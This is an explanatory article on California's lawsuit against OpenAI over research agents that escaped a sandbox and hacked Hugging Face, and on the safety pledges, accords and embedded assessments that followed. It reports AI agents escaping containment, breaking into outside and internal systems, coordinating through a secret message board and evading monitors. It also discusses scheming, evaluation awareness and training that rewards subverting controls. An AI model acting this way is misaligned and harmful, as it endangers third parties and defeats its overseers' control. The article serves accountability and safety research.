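# AI Companies' Safety Moves After California Sued OpenAI in November 2026

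## What California alleges and what it asks the court to order

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over AI systems that escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Within a week, the AI industry made several announcements about safety. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. On 22 November its chief scientist proposed limits that all the leading labs would share, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued that the industry must change course to keep humans in control. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have prompted these announcements, but judging that requires knowing what Bonta accuses OpenAI of and what a court could order it to do.

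A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and networks. Misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers or users intended. Labs first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's attempts and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. A lab can therefore hold many versions of a model that customers never see, including the experimental versions involved in the July incident.

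### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models, tools and data. In July, OpenAI was evaluating internal research models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. The models escaped, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

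California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) says there were 700 agents and that no human was directing them.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI, and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. By its own account, it learned days late that it had lost control of its agents,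 and only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's failure to notice matters more to the lawsuit than how clever the hack was, because Bonta's case is largely about supervision.

### The defendants and the two legal claims

Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the people of California. He names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure, and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The complaint also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add other people or firms later. Because the Foundation is a defendant, a court order could bind it as well as the business it controls. The state also wants penalties from each defendant separately.

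The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff has reason to believe but has not yet proved. No court has ruled on any of them.

One of the two claims rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI broke this law by failing to rein in its agents, which put the public at risk. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by falsely saying that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. To prove deception under the statute, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be misled, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead.

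The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights or safety, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues, in Boone's summary, that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. For this claim, California has to show a hazard, preferably an ongoing one, but not a false statement. The need to show a hazard helps explain why the complaint includes so much about incidents other than the Hugging Face attack.

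California Attorney General Bonta opens his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), by arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The pollution comparison fits this argument too, because a hospital or a small software firm gains nothing from a test inside OpenAI but has to harden its systems if the test can affect them. In the complaint, the state extends the argument to governments, businesses and anyone else who relies on a computer with an internet connection.

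Boone reports that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging paranoia. While those suits concern a product customers already use, California's new case concerns what a lab does with models before anyone outside it can buy or use them.

### The allegations

Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges that the models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks without help, and that OpenAI knew they behave unpredictably and sometimes act destructively or deceptively to finish a task. The versions OpenAI releases to the public have safeguards against this, but according to the complaint, OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during training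 and experiments.

There can be a good reason to remove a model's refusals, since measuring how well it can hack requires a model that will try. But without refusals, safety depends on the sandbox and on oversight. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and similar groups have testified to Congress that this oversight tends to be weak, with many frontier labs relying mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models under test or on written instructions for how a model should behave.

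Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" that the machines simply went rogue and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is slightly at odds with his allegation that the models do not behave predictably. The two claims are consistent if OpenAI only had to foresee the general kind of event, namely that capable agents without safeguards would eventually escape a weak sandbox and do damage. They are harder to reconcile if the state has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen this particular attack, part of which exploited a flaw nobody knew about. Much of the argument in court may be about which of these the state has to prove.

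The allegation about warning signs makes the broader reading easier to defend. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI has conceded much of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August, which shows that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. Ignoring them would mean it took a risk knowingly, as Bonta alleges, while missing them through poor monitoring would be bad enough for the nuisance claim but would make "knowingly" harder to prove.

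Independent evidence on this point is limited. On the day OpenAI published its 37-page report, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the same events. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had requested the analysis but limited it to 7 to 13 July, and it focuses on how the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board. It does not cover signs from several weeks earlier, so the best public evidence for those is OpenAI's own report. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, so what OpenAI admits is probably true, but it may not have admitted everything.

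California's deception claim is that OpenAI's public assurances did not match its practice. Bonta writes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, while telling users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its defences could not contain the models. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and he draws some of his material from OpenAI's own publications. To establish deception, the state does not need to prove the allegation about culture, but it must identify a specific assurance and prove that the company was doing something else.

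The state then argues that Hugging Face was one case among many. OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists some of the cases that Bonta cites:

- Agents got into RubyGems, a repository of code that other programs depend on, and there were further incidents at the German site DseWiki and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.
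- They took data from Australian government websites.
- Inside OpenAI itself, they obtained administrator access to key systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys.
- OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says that some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the complaint's phrase, "lost control", could cover anything from a brief escape that harmed nobody to something on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. The named cases are serious enough without that figure. They also support the nuisance claim better than a count does, because they show how the incidents affected outsiders.

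Bonta says nobody outside OpenAI can sort the 80 by severity partly because the company will not hand over the details. His office announced an investigation in September and served subpoenas. It received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties about selected incidents. Bonta calls this stonewalling. The complaint invokes only the nuisance provision and the Unfair Competition Law, so the stonewalling is not a separate legal claim. But it supports the argument that a court should step in, since Bonta can say that he tried to get the facts by asking.

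He also argues that the danger is growing. He alleges that the models OpenAI is now developing are far more advanced than those on the market, and that AI companies are racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors that then do the same. This forecast is harder to test than the record of July, but it matters legally because a judge weighing an order about future conduct has to consider future risk.

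### What the state wants the court to do

Bonta is asking for four kinds of remedy. An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law would bar OpenAI from continuing the practices the court finds unlawful. If the court accepted the deception claim, for instance, OpenAI could no longer describe its test environments as secure unless they were.

Abatement, a remedy under the nuisance claim, means removing the hazard. It could affect how OpenAI works more than a ban on misleading statements would. A judge might, for example, require particular forms of isolation for models with strong hacking skills or human monitoring of certain tests, and could oversee the company's compliance. Abatement is the part of the lawsuit most likely to change how OpenAI runs its experiments. It would also require a judge to decide technical questions that the labs themselves have not settled.

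The third remedy concerns money that OpenAI gained or others lost, and press accounts describe it in two ways. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to restore what people and organisations lost through its practices, which is restitution. Boone writes that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from its risky conduct, and Stanciuc uses the legal term for this, disgorgement. The two sums could be very different. Losses at Hugging Face and elsewhere would include measurable costs, such as those of investigating and cleaning up. The profit from an unsafe experiment is much harder to calculate because a test brings in no revenue itself, so the state would have to trace some share of the income from later products to the experiment.

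Finally, the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant that the court finds responsible, according to Smalley. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. As a hypothetical example, if the court counted only 80 incidents, two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted every user who relied on a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the two defendants would owe $5 billion. The penalty could therefore be trivial or the largest part of the case.

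### OpenAI's answer and the course of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the same day that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously, pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards since July, and promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

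In the statement, Pusateri disputes the charge of secrecy by calling OpenAI's efforts "extensive and transparent", but does not contest the facts of the attack or the count of more than 80 incidents.

Pointing out that other labs have the same problem is a weak legal defence. The deception claim is about OpenAI's own assurances, and another lab's escaped agents would not make those assurances true. The argument might even help the state, because the attack looks more foreseeable if the other labs had identified the problem before July. If they identified it only afterwards, OpenAI has a better case that the problem was new and took it by surprise. Pusateri did not say when they identified it.

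It has more force as a complaint about policy, because an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. Its competitors could keep testing models of similar ability under looser conditions, and the public would still be exposed to them. Bonta might answer that a state has to start with some company, and that OpenAI is a reasonable choice because its agents broke into Hugging Face.

As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling and no formal response from OpenAI. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days to respond after the complaint is delivered, which puts the deadline in mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI could deny the allegations, or it could argue that they would not violate either law even if they were all true. That second argument would probably threaten the nuisance claim most, because the judge would have to decide whether a doctrine developed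 around roads and rivers also covers a software experiment that escaped.

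## What the labs had promised before the lawsuit

By the time Bonta sued on 16 November, OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators and to hold back its models if safety required it. It had also signed a White House accord on audits. Only changes made after the suit can be attributed to it. Most of the labs' earlier promises date from September 2026, and some were much more specific than others, which made it easier to tell whether a lab had broken them. All were voluntary, though a specific public promise could still matter to the state's deception claim.

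### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly argued for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to expect that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he feared no one was prepared for the consequences. His worry stems largely from how OpenAI checks its models. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and OpenAI searches that text for signs of misalignment, a method known as chain-of-thought monitoring. The company tries to train models on their results but not on their written reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there.

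Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without writing anything down. Alignment training also has gaps. According to Pachocki, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) but did other things that violated the spirit of their training.

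Pachocki favoured a mix of safety research and coordinated slowdowns, but did not conclude that labs should stop training smarter models. He thought the strongest reason to train them quickly was that people will need capable AI to protect computer systems from hostile or runaway agents. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". A safety bar is a level of safety that a lab has to demonstrate before it develops its models further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already worked roughly like this, but each company wrote its own policy and could rewrite it. Pachocki wanted such policies to become widely mandated, and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

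Pachocki's essay expressed alarm but committed OpenAI to very little. He wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", where scaling means training with more computing power. He did not say when that would be needed or give anyone outside OpenAI a say in the decision. He also gave no figures for the shared bars, which he discussed again in November.

A companion post on how much of OpenAI's research AI had taken over also left the decision to the company. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The same post showed that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, which made the decision more urgent. After these posts, OpenAI could have kept training at full speed without breaking its word if it judged that it did not yet need to hold back.

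### The pledges of 12 September

Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan that included one step his company could take alone. He gave two reasons for slowing the growth in models' abilities. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

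Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk, though he was not proposing to halt training.

Anthropic immediately committed to the step it could take alone, which was to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a lab with what Amodei called "employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan,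 2026) reported that the access would be permanent.

The rest of Amodei's plan depended on other labs and on governments. He wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

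On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's step, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He pledged to give the evaluators desks, credentials, laptops and a right to publish.

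Those details made it the most specific promise of the period. It is fairly easy to check whether an evaluator has a company laptop and a login that works like a researcher's, and whether OpenAI can stop the evaluator from publishing. A promise to cooperate with outside experts would have been much harder to test.

Still, no one could compel either company to keep its pledge. An evaluator who lost access could only complain publicly or leave, which might hurt the company's reputation. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, noted in June that Anthropic had already walked back an earlier internal pledge on halting development. But Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had pledged.

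Two days after the essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Altman and Elon Musk were among those who responded favourably, but he was unconvinced himself. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked why the industry should regulate itself at all.

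His objection is weaker against embedded evaluators than against the rest of the plan, because outsiders with real access could catch a lab breaking its promises. But a lab that picks its own evaluators and sets their terms keeps considerable control over what they find. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that by 18 September a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had set out conditions that labs should meet when they embed evaluators.

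### OpenAI's terms for outside assessment

On 22 September, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch. This is useful because a check just before launch would come too late to prevent an accident during testing, like the one in July. But OpenAI named no partner and set no access terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). Ten days after Altman pledged "employee level" access, the company had not yet arranged it with anyone.

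OpenAI did publish a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts, with four priorities and seven principles for outside assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains two definitions the document depends on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must also include what uncertainty and risk remain.

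This might have helped in July. Hypothetically, OpenAI could have claimed that a particular sandbox would keep a particular model off the internet, assuming that the software around it had no undiscovered flaws. An assessor might have accepted the tests behind the claim but rejected the assumption, because a model skilled at hacking could find a new flaw. The safety case for running the experiment would then have failed unless OpenAI added other protections. The exercise depends on the assessor being free to question the assumptions. OpenAI wrote that access should let assessors "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards".

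One of the four priorities is to have outsiders examine the safety cases for training, evaluation, use inside OpenAI and release. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed the conditions attached to it. They would also check whether training rewards deception, evasion of restrictions, or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

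OpenAI also wants assessors to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and stop a model from giving meaningful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For this work it offers "grey box" access, a security-testing term for partial knowledge of a system's inner workings. It also wants tests under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls, which would cover much of what went wrong in July.

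Labs would get time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and could ask for redactions. A delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. Redactions are harder to judge, because a lab can have good reasons to protect a secret but may also want to hide an embarrassing result. These terms already limited the right to publish that Altman had promised.

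The document detailed the questions outsiders should ask but was much less definite about what they would receive. OpenAI wrote the principles and could change them, and an assessor could not have enforced anything before signing an agreement with the company.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on 29 September, and OpenAI later presented its evaluator programme as a way of meeting it. Officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models (Nolan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is only President Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to use on the day the accord was signed.

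Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The text runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

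- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. Companies should watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
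- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Checking whether a company has an auditor or a board committee is fairly easy, but judging whether it has done enough is much harder, because the four layers don't specify how strong the controls must be or how much an auditor may see. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of these practices. A company could therefore comply in part by continuing as before.

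The labs' commitments had no deadlines until after California sued. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

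The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense, but nobody announced a way to enforce them in the meantime. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Zuckerberg called it a start. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving the public. OpenAI's October firings soon gave critics of self-policing a new example, and Koch (2026) used them in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* to argue that the approach is dangerous.

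Lawsuits were a more immediate threat to OpenAI, which had already been sued before the attorney general's suit in November. By the end of September, Duball notes, OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs allege that the company broke California's computer fraud law.

The accord required less of OpenAI than Altman had promised two weeks earlier. OpenAI could satisfy it with an external auditor who had no desk at the company, no employee-level access and no right to publish. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November programme plausibly fulfils the accord, and points out that the company cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on which of the two promises it is judged against.

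### OpenAI's own repairs

OpenAI also changed how it ran its experiments. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The pause was a real restriction, although it covered only part of the company's training and OpenAI decided when to lift it. The technical report of 26 August and the independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research gave outsiders a record of what had gone wrong, but they did not restrict the next model.

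OpenAI's own post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a longer list of repairs. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause counts in OpenAI's favour because it stopped important work, but the incident shows that the company still could not reliably keep a model off the internet two months after the Hugging Face attack. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers Altman's speech on 23 September, three days into the pause. Altman called for global standards and told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable.

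OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to the November post, and has its strongest models continually test the containment. The company also requires safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, a figure that an outsider with access could test. The system helps only if someone notices the problem and gives the order, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

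Monitoring is therefore the most important fix. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, given deep access to OpenAI's systems, spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its internal agents and found serious gaps. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, the month before the lawsuit, describes several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also published that October, OpenAI said it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

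These repairs are more specific than most of the September promises, but OpenAI can reverse them at any time. A court could change that by including similar measures in an abatement order. The state could also use the company's specific claims against it, for example by trying to prove false its public statement that training runs have no internet access.

Some of the repairs may have come after the suit. *Managing frontier AI risk* dates from November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI published it before or after the 16th. Both pauses and the wider monitoring came before the suit. So did the idea of safety cases, which OpenAI defined on 22 September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on the day of the suit, describes the assessors' work as complementing the company's safety cases. The halt system and the ban on live internet access are harder to date. OpenAI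 may have had them running for weeks before it described them, or it may have announced them after it received the lawsuit.

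## The four outside organisations and what each will examine at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. According to the passages of the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, their initial work focuses on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, so OpenAI had reached at least one of the four agreements before Bonta sued on 16 November.

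### Why testing a finished model is not enough

OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside tests of hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. Some testers could read the model's chain of thought. Some experiments were too demanding for outsiders to run, as with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In those cases, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead, and changed some of those methods in response. This testing helped OpenAI decide what to release, but outsiders learned little from it about the models OpenAI was using only internally.

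Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, did much of that earlier testing. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July, which found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models Apollo compared it with. That date falls within the week that METR and Redwood Research later analysed, when OpenAI's internal research models were attacking Hugging Face. Apollo may have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing a model being prepared for release could not reveal what experimental models were doing elsewhere in the company.

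A model can also cause harm inside a lab long before anyone outside can use it. Apollo's examples are a model that starts running without the company's permission and one that tries to poison its successor. The second worry grows as labs hand more of their research to AI. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that models that misbehave while doing safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. An outsider who examined only the successor might find nothing odd, because the evidence would be in the records of the model that helped build it.

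Much of the risk also lies in the company's procedures. Outsiders testing a model through an ordinary interface cannot find out whether OpenAI's monitors cover every place the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the July attack, and testing the model alone would not have exposed this.

Models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, but Apollo cautioned that the newer model might just be showing its awareness less. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Records of training and everyday internal use can help, because they capture behaviour outside the scenarios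 that safety testers build.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded assessments start with at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assignments focus on alignment, with some attention to monitoring. None is mainly about security controls, although a weak sandbox let the agents out in July and OpenAI's own September document had called for tests of sandboxes and access controls. The assessors could therefore all report good results without showing whether OpenAI can contain its agents, which is central to California's case.

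### Apollo Research and the four claims about subversion

Apollo will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers have used that word for several things, so Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question to whether models ever try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms. This question is easier to answer because an assessor can often establish that a model tampered with a safeguard without proving what the model's ultimate goal was.

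Apollo published that document on 1 October, more than six weeks before the lawsuit. In it, Apollo set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to keep developing frontier AI safely. OpenAI's announcement gives Apollo nearly the same four to assess:

- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion.
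- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The last claim is worded more weakly than in October, when Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected". The assignment covers only whether it would be detectable. The warning signs before the July attack were detectable, and OpenAI still missed several. Apollo could confirm that a model's reasoning would reveal subversion without establishing whether anyone at OpenAI would notice.

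For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, including checkpoints from training, along with relevant training data and test results. It also promised records of how it intervened in training, details of its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and conversations with researchers who can explain the material. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

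Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this kind of work as verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Falsifying is usually easier. If Apollo's testers get a model to disable one of its controls, they have shown that strong tests can elicit subversion. If they fail, the model may be safe, or it may have recognised the tests, or the testers may not have tried the right thing. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied a training method that greatly reduced covert misbehaviour without eliminating it, but the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results.

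The claim about internal use concerns the past, so Apollo can search the records for counterexamples. Finding none would be reassuring if the records are complete and cover the models that matter. Apollo and OpenAI will also have to agree on what counts as a counterexample. In July, agents broke out of a sandbox, which is a control mechanism, so on a plain reading they subverted their controls. But this happened during an evaluation, which OpenAI might not class as internal use. A definition that narrow would exclude the incident that made outside assessment urgent.

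The strength of the other findings depends partly on whether the model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Apollo could test this by examining known cases. The more often the reasoning revealed what the model was doing, the more meaningful it would be to find no suspicious reasoning during internal use. Pachocki has said that OpenAI can rely on written reasoning less than before, so a good result for this model may not hold for the next.

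### What would support or refute "training did not incentivise subversion"

Reinforcement learning can unintentionally push a model towards getting round controls. This happens when the grader scores attempts that get round a control higher than attempts that work within it.

Suppose OpenAI has a model attempt a set of software tasks 10,000 times. In 9,900 attempts it stays within its restrictions, and it succeeds in 3,960 of them, or 40%. In the other 100 it breaks a restriction, and it succeeds in 90. The overall success rate is 40.5%, which would not look unusual in a summary. But attempts that break a restriction succeed more than twice as often as those that don't, so training will tend to make them more common. To discover this, Apollo would have to see individual attempts with their scores, sorted by what the model did.

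Suppose OpenAI has a monitor that gives a score of zero to any of these violations it catches. If it catches half, breaking the restriction still succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 40% for respecting it. The monitor would have to catch about 56% of violations to remove the average advantage of breaking the restriction. Even then, the violations it missed would earn high scores, so training could favour whatever kinds of subversion the monitor is worst at catching. Apollo therefore needs the monitoring records and the history of OpenAI's interventions as well as the scores.

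Apollo would also have to examine the tasks themselves. Even if a model never broke a restriction during training, the tasks might still have rewarded it for doing so. A more capable model trained on the same tasks could later discover this.

The claim would be well supported if Apollo found that getting round controls earned nothing extra across a broad sample of training tasks, and if the training records showed few attempts to do so, with low scores. Apollo could also give successive checkpoints the same tests to see whether subversion became more common as training went on. An increase would suggest that training was responsible, but no increase would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because later checkpoints may also be better at recognising tests.

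Apollo would need to find only one substantial set of tasks in which subverting controls was rewarded and OpenAI trained on the results to refute the claim. A single attempt among millions would be weak evidence, since its effect on the model might be negligible. The evidence would be much stronger if later checkpoints also subverted their controls more often.

Apollo already has some evidence of a problem. In July, it found that the reinforcement learning used on production models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader will reward. Its earlier work with OpenAI also showed that, as this training progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) offers a related explanation, that scheming is to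 be expected when training makes a model trade off competing objectives.

None of this refutes the claim, because a grader can reward a model for respecting its controls. But a model that puts its grader ahead of its developers may well subvert a control if it predicts that the grader would approve.

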